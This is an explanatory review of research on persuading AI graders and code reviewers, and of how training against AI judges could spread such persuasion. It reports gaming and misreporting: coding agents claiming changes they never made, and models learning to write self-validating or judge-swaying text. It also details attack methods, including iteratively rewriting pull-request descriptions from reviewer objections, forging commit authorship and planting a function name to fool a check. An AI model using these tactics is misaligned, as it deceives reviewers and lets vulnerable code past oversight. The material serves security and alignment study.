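Some early measurements used mathematics, where the wording around a solution should not affect its score. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive sentences to wrong solutions and had 14 models, all now old, score them from 0 to 5. The sentences used seven techniques, including flattery, pity and a claim that an expert had validated the answer. The largest score increases came from telling the model that it had supported similar reasoning in the past.

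Scores rose by up to 8%. For example, GPT-3.5-turbo's average on one set of competition problems went from 3.88 to 4.19. An increase that small would rarely turn a fail into a pass. The judges were already generous without persuasion, mostly giving these wrong solutions more than 3 out of 5. Some techniques barely worked. Appeals to pity raised the average in only 7 of 24 combinations of model and problem set, and lowered it in several others.

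The effects on code were much larger, at least with older models. The first experiment in *When AI Agrees Too Much* used 247 source files with a known vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can exploit) and 250 files in which developers had fixed one. Each model looked for vulnerabilities in a file, without seeing its name or project, under one of five framings: neutral, a weak or strong suggestion that the code was free of bugs, or a weak or strong suggestion that it contained one. In the original version of the paper, from March 2026, calling the code bug-free cut detection by 16 to 93 percentage points across four models. In the October revision, which added two newer models, detection fell by 21.9 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 6.9 points for Claude Opus 4.5. The drop for Opus 4.5 was small enough to be chance.

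Under the neutral framing, some of these models flagged almost every file, so they would have caught almost every vulnerable one even without being able to tell vulnerable files from fixed ones. Five of the six raised an alarm on at least 88% of the files that developers had already fixed. Some of those alarms were right because the files contained other bugs, but 75% of the 240 that the researchers examined were false. The bug-free framing seems to have made the models more reluctant to raise alarms, and the alarms they still raised were better founded. The share with a correct justification rose from 42.4% to 58.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 54.0% to 61.5% for Opus 4.5.

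The 93-point drop probably overstates how much the framing reduced the reviewer's ability. It may still be a fair guide to what such a reviewer would let through, since a vulnerable change gets merged whether the reviewer misses the flaw or sees it and does not report it. The more serious limitation is that the framing in this experiment did not come through text that an author controls, whereas someone trying to steer a reviewer has to use the description, the commit message and the code comments.

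### Pull requests written to persuade

The second experiment in *When AI Agrees Too Much* used those channels. The researchers took 33 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities from 20 open-source projects, reversed the fix for each one, and submitted each reversal as a new pull request. Claude Code reviewed 17 of them using the projects' own review prompts, and CodeRabbit reviewed the other 16. Two researchers read each review and counted it as an approval only if it recommended merging and raised no more than minor concerns.

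In the baseline, the description and commit message contained only the names of the changed files. Claude Code approved one of 17 changes, and CodeRabbit approved three of 16. All three CodeRabbit approvals came from a fault in its software, which the researchers reported to the company. When they simulated a fix, CodeRabbit rejected all three changes.

Crude persuasion was ineffective. The researchers used fixed templates that cited an expert author, declared the code correct or misstated the purpose of the change, and tried every combination on all 33 vulnerabilities. Only one change was approved, and that result did not recur when they repeated the review. Sometimes the templates had the opposite effect. Claude Code had approved one change with the plain text, but rejected it when the description claimed to add the protection that the code removed. In another review, it wrote that real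 security engineers would not need to state their credentials in a code comment.

The researchers then had a language model write the description of the change. They told it to argue from the diff that the change was necessary and safe, to follow the project's conventions, and to avoid appeals to authority. If the reviewer rejected the change, the model read the review and rewrote the description to answer the objections, repeating this up to ten times.

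| Text accompanying the change | Approved by Claude Code | Approved by CodeRabbit |
|---|---|---|
| File names only | 1 of 17 | 3 of 16 |
| First persuasive description | 8 of 17 | 7 of 16 |
| After up to ten revisions | 17 of 17 | 15 of 16 |

The first persuasive description has an injection effect of about 41 percentage points on Claude Code and 25 on CodeRabbit. With revisions, the effects grow to 94 and 75 points. The samples are so small that one case shifts an effect by about six points, so the difference between the two products means little, but the rise after revision is far too large to be chance. A stricter experiment would have corrected for the baseline text being much shorter than the persuasive text. The failed templates partly address this problem, because they also added text but did not increase the effect.

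The researchers tested how many approvals repeated attempts would produce by luck. They resubmitted each rejected baseline change ten times, and Claude Code approved 4% of these submissions and CodeRabbit 8%. For each of the 17 changes that had been approved only after revision, they also had the writing model generate ten new persuasive descriptions without seeing any reviews. Claude Code approved 14% of these and CodeRabbit 4%, and none of the approvals survived all five repeat reviews. By comparison, the approvals in the main experiment held up in 76% of repeat reviews with Claude Code and 66% with CodeRabbit. Reading the rejections evidently helped the writing model much more than extra attempts did.

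The successful arguments were specific, and some sound like things an experienced engineer might say. In one description, the argument was that a flawed security control is worse than none because it creates false confidence. Another description included a formal proof that nobody could bypass the authorization rules. The reviewer gave that change 10 out of 10 for security, although it reopened such a bypass. The only change that never got through restored a call to a function that runs text as program code, and CodeRabbit objected to that call in every round.

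The March version reported a success rate of 88% against Claude Code, where the attacker could revise the framing, and 35% against GitHub Copilot. The revised paper drops the Copilot test and replaces the Claude Code figure with the 17 out of 17 above. In the Claude Code runs, the same model wrote and judged the descriptions, which may have helped the attack because a model could be unusually good at finding arguments that convince it. But the text was clearly responsible for the approvals, because when the researchers removed all of it, the only changes that still passed were those that had passed with plain text.

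An attacker can rehearse in private because many open-source projects publish their review prompts. The attacker can run a copy of the reviewer for less than $2 per attempt and submit only the version that passed, so the project's maintainers don't see the rejected ones.

### Fifteen descriptions of the same change

The persuasive descriptions differed from case to case, so the experiment could not show which kinds of claim work best. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) addressed that question by pairing each code change with many different descriptions. It started with 150 reversed security fixes from ten common classes of vulnerability. Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a title and description for each reversal under each of 15 framings, which made 2,250 pull requests. The framings fall into four groups.

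| What the description relies on | Examples | Where a reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about the change | It only tidies the code; tests cover it | The diff |
| Claims about the rest of the code | The deleted check duplicates another; the change repairs a bug | Other files in the repository |
| Claims about outside facts | The team already approved this; another package requires it; an expert found it safe | Records elsewhere, if they exist |
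| Pressure or distraction | Customers are suffering an outage; dense jargon; a long list of invented minor edits | Depends on the claim |

Eight models acted as reviewers. Each could read the diff, open other files, search the code and look at recent pull requests before deciding. Melo and colleagues instructed the models to review the pull request but did not mention security, because they wanted to see whether the models would raise security concerns on their own. A team that cares about security would normally ask its reviewer to check for it, so that reviewer might do better.

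Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 (an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu) rejected roughly 70% or more of the vulnerable changes under every framing. The other five models did much worse, and their results depended heavily on the description. They rejected fewer than 40% of the changes when the description claimed that the change already had approval, that another package required it, or that it fixed a bug. They rejected more than half when the description presented the change as a security improvement, probably because the diff visibly deletes security code.

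Melo and colleagues conclude that framing works best when the reviewer cannot check the claim against the diff. The behavior of GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest OpenAI model, fits this well. When a description said that new tests covered the change, the model often noticed that the diff contained no tests and rejected it. When the description of an identical diff said that the team had already agreed on the change in an earlier discussion, nothing in the diff contradicted the claim, and the model tended to approve. Framing can also affect how closely the reviewer looks. GPT-5.4-nano was about three times as likely to check the list of changed files when a description was padded with invented edits as when it opened with a supposed expert assessment.

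### Checkable and uncheckable claims

Whether a reviewer can check a claim depends partly on what it can access. To confirm that a deleted check has a duplicate in another file, a model needs to be able to search the repository, not just see the diff. Similarly, a reviewer that can search a company's issue tracker could check a claim of prior approval by looking up the decision. The reviewers in SEVRA-BENCH could list recent pull requests, but they were working in isolated test copies with a compressed history, so they could have concluded little from the absence of a record.

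Tools for checking claims don't help if the reviewer doesn't use them. Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI, could have looked for the duplicate safeguards that descriptions mentioned. Instead, it repeatedly approved the deletion of "redundant" code without looking for them, and repeated the author's explanation as its own.

A reviewer can also check badly. In one case from *When AI Agrees Too Much*, CodeRabbit checked whether a web page made certain text safe before displaying it by searching the file for the function that does this. The attacking model had learned from an earlier review what the search would be, so it put the function's name in a comment. The search found the comment and CodeRabbit withdrew its objection, although the page was as unsafe as before. The search had confirmed only that the name was in the file, not that the program called the function.

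Not every uncheckable claim is persuasive. The fixed templates that cited an expert gained nothing with Claude Code or CodeRabbit, though neither product could have verified the expertise. In the mathematics experiment by Hwang and colleagues, telling the judge that most people agreed with a solution raised scores in only 11 of 24 combinations, compared with 22 for appealing to the judge's own past verdicts. The claims that worked best in SEVRA-BENCH stated openly that the change altered the program's behavior and gave a reason for it, so a reviewer that noticed the alteration already had an explanation, which a bare assurance that the code is fine would not provide.

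Framings that relied on pressure gave the least consistent results across models. Descriptions of a customer emergency lowered the rejection rate of xAI's Grok Code Fast to 10%, its lowest under any framing. The same descriptions led DeepSeek V4-Flash to reason for longer, and its rejection rate was 80%. A team therefore can't infer how its own reviewer will react to pressure from results for a different model.

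Even the strong reviewers responded to framing differently. Claude Opus 4.7 described the pull request as deceptive in about a quarter of its reviews, for example by calling the justification fabricated. GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 1%, although it was about as good at rejecting the changes and investigated more thoroughly than any other model. As with directives, a team that relies on its reviewer to report manipulation may get no report even when the reviewer reaches the right verdict.

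### One reviewer, one diff, two verdicts

GLM-5 did worst when the description claimed prior approval. Melo and colleagues looked at the changes it approved under that framing and found that over 80% of its verdicts on the same code under other descriptions were rejections. In one case, GLM-5 rejected a diff for removing critical security features under false pretenses, then approved the identical code as a correct implementation of an agreed clean-up.

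GLM-5 may well have been able to recognise most of these flaws and been persuaded by the claim of approval not to object, but the 80% figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Each model reviewed each pull request only once, and a model's verdict can differ between runs. Even if a reviewer ignored the descriptions and approved one bad change in five at random, it would reject about 80% of the changes it had approved under one description when it reviewed them under another.

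Two other observations make it unlikely that chance explains the whole effect. Across the benchmark, GLM-5 scored worst under the prior-approval framing, whereas a reviewer that ignored descriptions would have scored about the same under every framing. GLM-5's written reasons also changed with the description, and it cited the supposed earlier decision as grounds for approval. Repeating the review of each change several times under each framing would show how much of the 80% is due to the description.

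### How the choice of cases affects the rates

The rejection rates in SEVRA-BENCH cover only 1,062 of the 2,250 pull requests. To save money and concentrate on harder cases, Melo and colleagues first ran two cheap reviewers, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, on the full set and removed the 1,188 pull requests that both rejected.

This makes strong reviewers look worse than they would on the full set. If a reviewer rejected 80% of the retained pull requests and all 1,188 of the easier ones, it would reject 91% of the full set, and its false approval rate would be 9% instead of 20%. The rates are therefore useful for comparing reviewers on difficult cases, but a poor estimate of how often a reviewer would approve a vulnerable change picked without regard to difficulty.

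Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano are also among the eight reviewers in the results. Every retained case is one that at least one of them got wrong, so the selection partly explains their poor scores. The cases were not selected for the other six models' errors, so Grok Code Fast's results are much better evidence of weakness than GPT-5.4-nano's, even though both are near the bottom.

The filter also interferes with comparisons between framings. In the full set, every framing accompanied the same 150 changes. In the retained set, framings that fooled the two cheap reviewers kept more of their pull requests than framings that fooled neither, which lost most of theirs. The changes that remain under a weak framing are disproportionately those with flaws that are hard to spot under any description. This probably makes weak framings look stronger than they are and narrows the gap between them and a claim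 of prior approval. The ranking is still likely to be right, because prior approval was also among the framings that most often got past the cheap reviewers.

SEVRA-BENCH doesn't isolate the effect of injection because it has no condition with a neutral description. The closest is a framing that keeps the text short and forgettable, which is still meant to discourage scrutiny. All of the pull requests are also bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would get a perfect score. A reviewer can also reject a change without understanding what is wrong with it. On one class of memory error, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 gave a security reason for rejecting only 30% and 20% of the changes, respectively. They often described the programming mistake correctly but did not connect it to an attack.

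Other biases could instead make the attack look less effective than it is. The vulnerabilities are public, so the models may have seen the original fixes in training and recognised the reversed code. An attacker with a new vulnerability might do better. Each description also got only one attempt, without the revision that worked so well against Claude Code and CodeRabbit.

### A stricter test with much lower rates

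In *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, persuasive text alone led Claude Sonnet 5 to falsely approve 1.3% to 8.2% of 159 cases, depending on the method, and GPT-5.5 to falsely approve 1.3%. The 8.2% rate came from revising the description after each rejection. The same approach had reached 88%, and later 100%, against Claude Code. Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap.

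The reviewer's configuration probably matters most. In the later experiment, the prompt told the reviewer to inspect every changed part for itself and to confirm that the author had dealt with earlier objections, and the reviewer could run the code. *When AI Agrees Too Much* used each project's existing prompt and denied Claude Code's requests to execute anything. A reviewer that can send the program a malicious request doesn't have to decide whether a proof of the program's safety is convincing. The later experiment's models were probably better too, but nobody has tested the newer models under the older configuration, so it is hard to separate the effect of the models from that of the configuration.

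The later experiment also allowed at most five reviews per case, while the earlier one allowed up to eleven. This difference can explain little of the gap for Claude Code, since all 17 of its approvals came within the first five reviews. It could matter more for CodeRabbit, which took longer to persuade.

The later experiment also counted an approval as a success only if a working exploit proved that the flaw was still in the approved code. This rule should seldom disqualify a purely textual attack, because changing a description doesn't change the code. It has more effect on which vulnerabilities the test includes. Each of the 159 came with a working exploit, so a reviewer with the same tools as the experimenter has a chance of demonstrating the flaw. In the earlier experiment, two researchers confirmed that each change undid the original fix, but they did not have to exploit the resulting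 flaw. The 159 vulnerabilities also date from 2014 to 2024, which gave the models more time to learn about them in training.

The high figures apply to reviewers that read code and arguments about code, and the low ones to demanding reviewers that can also run tests, so neither result is a general rate for persuasive text. Even the 8.2% may include some flaws that Sonnet 5 would have missed under a neutral description.

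### Where honest explanation ends

The experimenters in these studies set out to deceive the reviewer, so it was easy to call their descriptions manipulative, but agents also write false descriptions in ordinary work. Gong and colleagues used an automatic score to compare the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents with the code, and flagged 406 (1.7%) as clear mismatches. The score was based on signs such as a description that mentions tests when no test file changed. In a check against human labels, about a quarter of the flagged pull requests were not clear mismatches, and the score missed almost half of the clear mismatches, so the true rate could be somewhat higher than 1.7%.

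People then classified 432 descriptions that matched the code poorly or only in part. The most common problem was claiming changes that the agent had never made, which occurred in 45.4% of them. Another 22.0% left out significant changes. There is no sign that the agents were trying to deceive anyone, and many of the false claims probably came from agents that described a plan and then failed to carry it out.

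On average, the mismatches did not help get changes accepted. Projects merged 28.3% of the mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the rest. But GitHub's Copilot agent produced 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests, and projects merged only 3.4% of those. Projects merged about 62% of the mismatched pull requests from the other four agents. That is still below the usual rate, but most of these inaccurate descriptions did not prevent a merge. The figures do not show whether the merged code was good, or whether the reviewers noticed the mismatch and accepted the code anyway.

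Intent is therefore a poor criterion. A reviewer usually can't determine it, and a false claim that another function performs the security check does the same damage whether the author was lying or mistaken. A more practical test is whether checking the claim would change the verdict. In the example of the deleted permission check, suppose the author writes that the check has moved. If the reviewer finds it in the new place, the approval is still justified, and the description was useful because it showed the reviewer where to look. If the reviewer can't find the check anywhere, the approval is no longer justified, which means it depended on the author's word.

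According to SC Media, the company Manifold Security got a Claude-based reviewer to approve malicious code by putting a trusted developer's name and email address on the commit, which Git lets anyone do. The commit's authorship was an unverified claim. The reviewer could have been right to give a trusted colleague's work some credit, but not based only on a name the sender had typed in.

When the reviewer can't check a claim, the test gives no immediate answer, but the reviewer can work out what its verdict would be without the claim. If it would approve the change anyway, the claim is harmless. If it would reject the change, approval depends entirely on trust in the author, and someone with access to the missing records needs to check the claim before the change merges.

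The test misses statements that are true but irrelevant to the standard. Customers may really be suffering an outage, but that does not make a vulnerable change safe. The reviewer has to ask whether such a statement, if true, would be a reason to approve. Omissions are harder to catch, because a description that lists nine harmless edits and leaves out the tenth may contain no false sentence to check. It still gives the false impression that the list is complete, and the reviewer can test that only by reading the whole diff.

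## How selection for approval can produce injections nobody intended

Claude Code and CodeRabbit approved vulnerable changes after researchers had told a model to write persuasive descriptions. Selection can have the same result without anyone asking for persuasion. Suppose a company trains the next version of its executor to imitate only the outputs that its AI reviewer approves. Most of these outputs may be good work, but some are bad work with wording that happened to sway the reviewer, and the next executor learns from both. If the company repeats this process, that wording becomes more common.

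Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls its general version of this argument the behavioral selection model. In that model, a pattern in an AI's reasoning spreads to the extent that it leads to behavior that gets the pattern selected, whatever the reviewer's reasons. Its final frequency also depends on how likely it was at the start. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) represents every kind of evaluation by a "reward frequency", which is how often each action earns a reward in each situation. This measure leaves out who evaluates the agent and by what criteria, so an approval won by wording counts as much as one won by good work.

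### The selection rule

Consider only the outputs that fail the standard, some of which contain a particular pattern of text. The process keeps what the reviewer approves and builds the next round from copies of it. The odds of the pattern are the share of outputs that contain it divided by the share that don't. After each round,

new odds = old odds × (approval rate with the pattern / approval rate without it)

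Suppose 20 of 1,000 bad outputs contain the pattern, and the reviewer approves 30% of those and 5% of the others. Then 6 outputs with the pattern and 49 without it remain, so the pattern's share rises from 2% to about 11%. The odds that an output contains the pattern grow sixfold again in each later round.

| Rounds of selection | Bad outputs with the pattern | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|
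| 0 | 2% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 11% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 42% | 15.6% |
| 3 | 82% | 25.4% |

By the end, the reviewer approves more than four times as many bad outputs as it did at the start, although neither the reviewer nor the work has changed. Someone who watched only the approval rate would conclude that the executor was improving.

The pattern's growth depends on the ratio of the two approval rates, whereas the injection effect is the difference between them. A very strict reviewer might approve 0.1% of bad outputs without the pattern and 0.6% with it. The injection effect is only half a percentage point, but the pattern's odds still grow sixfold per round. A low false approval rate therefore doesn't stop this selection, as long as the process generates enough outputs for some to survive.

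The rule assumes perfect copying. If the next executor left the pattern out of a third of the outputs that should have had it, the first round would end at about 7% instead of 11%. The rule also assumes that approval rates stay constant, though a reviewer's owner might notice the pattern and change the prompt. Finally, it ignores chance, which matters in small batches. Among 50 bad outputs, only one would contain the pattern at first, and the reviewer would have a 70% chance of rejecting it, which would eliminate the pattern.

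### Training is slower for rare patterns

Reinforcement learning usually adjusts a model's weights instead of copying its outputs. In policy-gradient training, the model produces outputs, a reward function scores them, and the algorithm changes the weights slightly to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In a common variant, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's score with the group's average.

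Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents the training of an open-weight model, includes an approximate equation for how a behavior spreads under GRPO:

dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

Here π is the share of outputs that show the behavior, L is the log-odds of the behavior, and t is training time. The constant κη describes the learning speed of the training recipe. The behavior's advantage, g, is the gap in reward between outputs with and without it, measured in standard deviations of the rewards within a group.

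When the process copies outputs, L rises by the same amount every round, about 1.8 in the example above. In Reflection AI's equation, the rise also depends on π(1 − π), which is 0.25 when half the outputs show the behavior and about 0.02 when 2% do. The rise is smaller for a rare behavior because the algorithm learns only from the outputs it samples, and few of them show the behavior.

The difference is much larger for very rare patterns. With the approval rates in the example, copying takes eight rounds to bring a pattern from one in a million outputs to more than half of them, and three rounds if the pattern starts at 2%. Under the equation, with g held constant, the one-in-a-million pattern takes roughly 18,000 times as long as the 2% pattern. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* also describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the starting point strongly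 influences what training produces.

Reflection AI has good evidence for a related equation that predicts how much the reward itself will rise. After the researchers fitted the learning constant on one run, the predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. A simpler predictor, based on the starting model's best result in several attempts, correlated at 0.46. The evidence for the behavior equation is more limited. The equation correctly predicted whether certain misbehaviors would grow or shrink under different reward functions, but the examples Reflection AI reports are matters of style, such as heavy use of templates and needless formatting.

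The equation also treats each behavior separately, although similar outputs depend on many of the same weights. Reinforcing mild self-praise could make stronger self-praise more likely before the model has ever produced the stronger kind, so some rare patterns probably spread faster than the equation implies.

### Text that only accompanies approval

Wording can spread even if it has no effect on the reviewer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for it.

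Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe such effects with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that depends only on the text of an output, it reads

change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

where s measures how strongly an output shows the trait and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies that output's probability. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the outputs that gain probability tend to be the ones that show the trait. For a pattern that is either present or absent, and a process that copies approved outputs, this gives the same result as the selection rule. Nothing in the equation requires the trait to cause the reward.

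Soubki and colleagues tested this on a model with half a billion parameters, which answered arithmetic questions with four options. Each prompt included a hint that another person had suggested a particular answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the hints were right at least half the time during training, the trained models followed almost every wrong hint in the test. Hints that were right 25% of the time or less, no better than guessing, had almost no influence by the end of training.

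An executor could pick up misleading phrases in a similar way. If its good work often comes with a statement that every check has passed, training on that work also reinforces the statement, even if the reviewer has never approved bad work. The executor may then add the statement to bad work, where it could sway the reviewer.

The Price equation explains a change from one training step to the next but, as Soubki and colleagues acknowledge, cannot forecast a whole run by itself. That requires a further assumption about how the model will change, such as the one in Reflection AI's equation.

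### A pattern has to appear before it can spread

Selection can't act on a pattern that no output contains. If each output contains it with probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in N independent outputs is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each output has a 1 in a million chance (p) of containing an injection, the chance that at least one of 100,000 outputs (N) contains one is about 9.5%. The reviewer also has to approve such an output. If it approves 30% of them, the chance of at least one approved example falls to about 3%.

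Large training runs give rare patterns many more chances to appear. Reflection AI's main run produced over 100 million outputs in four weeks. In that many outputs, a one-in-a-million pattern would be expected to appear about 100 times, and a one-in-a-billion pattern would have a 9.5% chance of appearing, the same as in the smaller example.

This condition also applies when developers want a behavior. Reflection AI wanted its model to decline factual questions it could not answer, but the starting model rarely did. The engineers first trained it on examples of declining, because reinforcement learning cannot strengthen a behavior that is absent. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that the reward function can evaluate only what the model tries.

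For text aimed at a reviewer, p is hard to estimate and may change suddenly. A language model's outputs reflect its training data, which is likely to include discussions of prompt injection and a great deal of self-promotion. An executor that has learned that a model will grade its work may be much more likely to write for that model, and one that has read a web page containing a directive may copy the text. A developer who estimates p from a sample of ordinary outputs could therefore underestimate it in the situations where it is highest.

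*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models often learned to exploit loopholes, including one in self-evaluation, without anyone telling them to. But the experimenters built a loophole into each of their four games, so these loopholes may have been easier to find than a phrase that sways a careful reviewer.

### Scores reward small steps

Selection can't favor any output under a pass/fail verdict until at least one passes. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of attempts at the same task, so if the reviewer rejects all eight attempts, the group provides no training signal. At a 5% approval rate, about two groups in three are rejected entirely. Reflection AI's trainer discards groups in which every output earns the same reward, and its engineers screened out such cases in advance for the questions on factual knowledge.

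A judge that gives scores makes smaller improvements visible. It might give a bad output 3.0 out of 10, and 3.2 if the same output ends with a confident sentence. Both versions would fail, but training can still reinforce the sentence, and the next small improvement can build on it.

A reviewer whose verdicts vary from run to run provides a faint signal even with pass/fail decisions. Suppose the closing sentence raises the chance of approval from 5% to 6%. An experimenter would need about 8,000 outputs of each kind to detect that difference reliably. About 400 of each would be enough to detect the rise in score from 3.0 to 3.2, if scores typically vary by about a point. Training faces the same noise, although it doesn't involve a statistical test.

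People who attack agents on purpose face the same difficulty. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) found that random suffixes almost never succeeded, but a generator they trained with a graded comparison score succeeded much more often.

Selection can reach self-praise more easily than a full directive because self-praise is already common. Executors often end by reporting that the work is complete and tested, so p could be several percent. The claims can also become stronger one word at a time, with each version scoring slightly better than the last. Reflection AI saw enough of this "self-validation" to penalise it as a way of gaming its reward for helpfulness. A directive is harder to develop gradually, because ordinary work rarely contains anything like an order to the reviewer and an incomplete order is unlikely to raise the score.

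In principle, selection could move the wording from praising the work to stating that it deserves a pass, and then to demanding one, but only if each stage scored better than the one before. The stronger reviewers of 2026 mostly ignored plain orders but were more open to specific arguments, so selection for their approval would more likely stop at persuasive framing.

A model can learn to write text that raises a judge's scores if those scores are its training reward. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, researchers trained a model this way to write preambles, short texts that another model received before answering. The answers scored higher, and the method still worked with judges and answering models not used in training. The researchers describe it as virtually undetectable, because nobody edits the answer itself. They were deliberately trying to raise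 the scores, though, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces such text by accident.

### Training, search and resubmission

Training changes the executor's weights, but selection can also act on the prompt that the executor receives or on a single piece of work.

| Process | What it changes | Spread of a rare pattern | Where the pattern remains |
|---|---|---|---|
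| Training | The model's weights | Slow at first, then fast | In any later output of the model |
| Search over prompts or programs | A stored prompt or program | Immediate, if the candidate that produces it wins | In any output made with that prompt or program |
| Resubmission until approval | One piece of work | Within one session | In the approved work and anything the agent saves |

A search procedure tries many candidates, keeps the best and makes variations on them. *SPLICE* (2026) does this with prompts. In one run on SST-5, a test in which a model labels the sentiment of sentences, the best prompt's accuracy rose from 54.0% to 59.2%, and about two-thirds of that gain came by the fourth generation. After the first step, the surviving prompts all scored about the same, so small differences determined which one ranked first.

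SPLICE's score on that test is accuracy on sentences with known labels, so wording can't sway it. If an AI judge supplied the score, the same procedure could favor a prompt that made the executor's answers sound better. A small effect of wording could decide between near-equal candidates. Such a search is less likely than training to discover a rare pattern, because it usually tries far fewer candidates. But it adopts the winning prompt whole, including any wording that didn't help it win. A person could find a suspicious instruction more easily in the prompt than in the weights, although a harmless-looking request to explain the benefits of each change might have the same effect.

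Selection can occur even with a single agent if it resubmits its change after each rejection. If each review were an independent draw, a bad change with a 5% chance of approval would have a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, and one with a 30% chance would have a 97% chance. Reviews of the same change are not independent, because a reviewer that has found a serious flaw will often find it again. The agent gains more by reading the objections and rewriting its description to answer them, as happened with Claude Code and CodeRabbit, than by resubmitting the same text. It can also fix the code, which is the purpose of a review.

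Selection continues after deployment in a looser form. *Alignment by Socialization* describes a customer who gives the next job to the agent instance that completed the last one. If the customer's only evidence of completion is an AI reviewer's approval, an instance that has learned how to obtain approvals gets more work.

These processes can reinforce one another. A company may train its next executor on transcripts of approved work, including sessions in which the reviewer objected and then approved after the agent changed only its description. Without those transcripts, the tactic would have emerged slowly in training, but now training starts with many approved examples of it. Starting frequency matters so much in Reflection AI's equation that even if only a few percent of the transcripts show the tactic, most of the protection that rarity provides could be lost.

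### Varied training

Training an executor on many kinds of task may make some tricks more common, even though a trick that works on only one kind is less likely to dominate. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The prediction comes from trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published the paper on 3 December 2026.

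Suppose a training run has 1,000 updates. With a single task, all 1,000 can improve the skills it requires. If the updates are split evenly across 100 unrelated tasks, the skills specific to each task get only 10, while a habit that is rewarded on every task still gets 1,000.

*Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works through a toy version of this argument. It defines a reward-seeker as a model that habitually reasons about how to obtain reward and acts on that reasoning. The model's expected reward in an environment is

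R = P · S + (1 − P) · K

where P is the probability that the model reasons about reward, S is how well it does when it reasons that way, and K is how well it does otherwise, using skills that it has learned for that environment. Training in one environment changes these quantities in the others, to a degree that depends on how well each transfers. When reward-seeking transfers well, local skills hardly transfer at all and reward-seeking has an advantage at the start, adding environments eventually makes reward-seeking win. *Physics of RL* also finds that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it takes.

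Local skill can win in the same model if training improves it quickly enough. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including that every output either is or isn't reward-seeking, that the effects of different environments simply add up, and that progress in local skill doesn't help a reward-seeker.

Some evidence suggests that habits of this kind transfer between graded tasks. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on badly flawed tasks, and its cheating carried over to other graded tasks. It carried over to ordinary requests only when the researchers made those look graded too.

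If the same AI judge scores an executor's code, essays and research summaries, a phrase that raises the judge's scores helps on all of them, and adding tasks increases the phrase's advantage over skills specific to each task. If the tasks have different kinds of grader, such as test suites, human raters and several unrelated models, a phrase that works on only one judge loses most of that advantage. But a general habit of working out what the current grader rewards could still transfer between graders, and variety among them might even favor it.

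### What can hold selection back

If a reviewer is equally likely to approve bad work with or without the pattern, the ratio is 1 and the pattern doesn't spread by swaying that reviewer. If the reviewer treats the pattern as a warning sign, the ratio falls below 1 and selection removes it. Crude persuasion sometimes made Claude Code less likely to approve a change, so an executor that learned from those verdicts might well learn to avoid it. Reflection AI's first attempt at training for helpfulness collapsed when the model exploited its reward model, and a stronger judge helped there too.

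Still, a robustness test covers the patterns its designers thought of, while selection acts on whatever the executor produces. With Gemini 3 Pro, for example, an injection's effect depended on its position in the paper, and an optimizer that tried several positions would keep the one that worked. Even a reviewer with an average ratio close to 1 can be swayed by some injections, and the executor has many chances to produce them during a long training run.

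Many training objectives also include a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the trained model's probabilities move away from the original ones. If the objective is the average reward minus β times this divergence, and approval is worth 1 point, the pattern's odds in the best possible model are

final odds = starting odds × e^(d/β)

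where d is the difference between the approval rates with and without the pattern. In the running example d is 0.25. With β = 0.1, a pattern that starts in 2% of bad outputs levels off at about 20%, and with β = 0.05 at about 75%. A pattern that starts at one in a million would reach only about 12 in a million with the larger penalty. So the penalty can be very effective against exotic directives and much less so against self-praise, which the starting model already produces. It also restrains useful changes, which gives developers a reason to keep it small.

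Good work usually wins more approvals, which is perhaps the best reason to doubt that injections will take over. Suppose that 20% of an executor's outputs are good and the reviewer approves 90% of those. The bad outputs are as before, with the pattern in 2% of them, and none of the good ones contains it. After two rounds of copying approved outputs, about 98% of all outputs are good. The pattern has reached 42% of the bad outputs, as the rule predicts, but bad outputs are now so rare that it appears in less than 1% of the total.

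That result requires the executor to be capable of good work on the task. If the task is too hard, there may be no good outputs for a bad one to compete with, since GRPO compares outputs only with other attempts at the same task. When all of those attempts are bad, an approved one may differ from the rest only in its wording. Training then teaches the executor to persuade the reviewer on exactly the tasks it can't do. Average performance can hide this, because an executor may do honest work on 95% of tasks and still learn from the other 5% what to write when it fails.

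## Observed cases of models shaping output for an AI judge

Models trained against an AI judge have repeatedly produced text that raised their scores without improving the work, in several cases without being asked to. Some of this text was nearly empty, and some falsely claimed that the answer met the judge's criteria. The researchers who ran this training do not describe any explicit orders to the judge. The only proposal for an actual injection came from a search program working on a puzzle.

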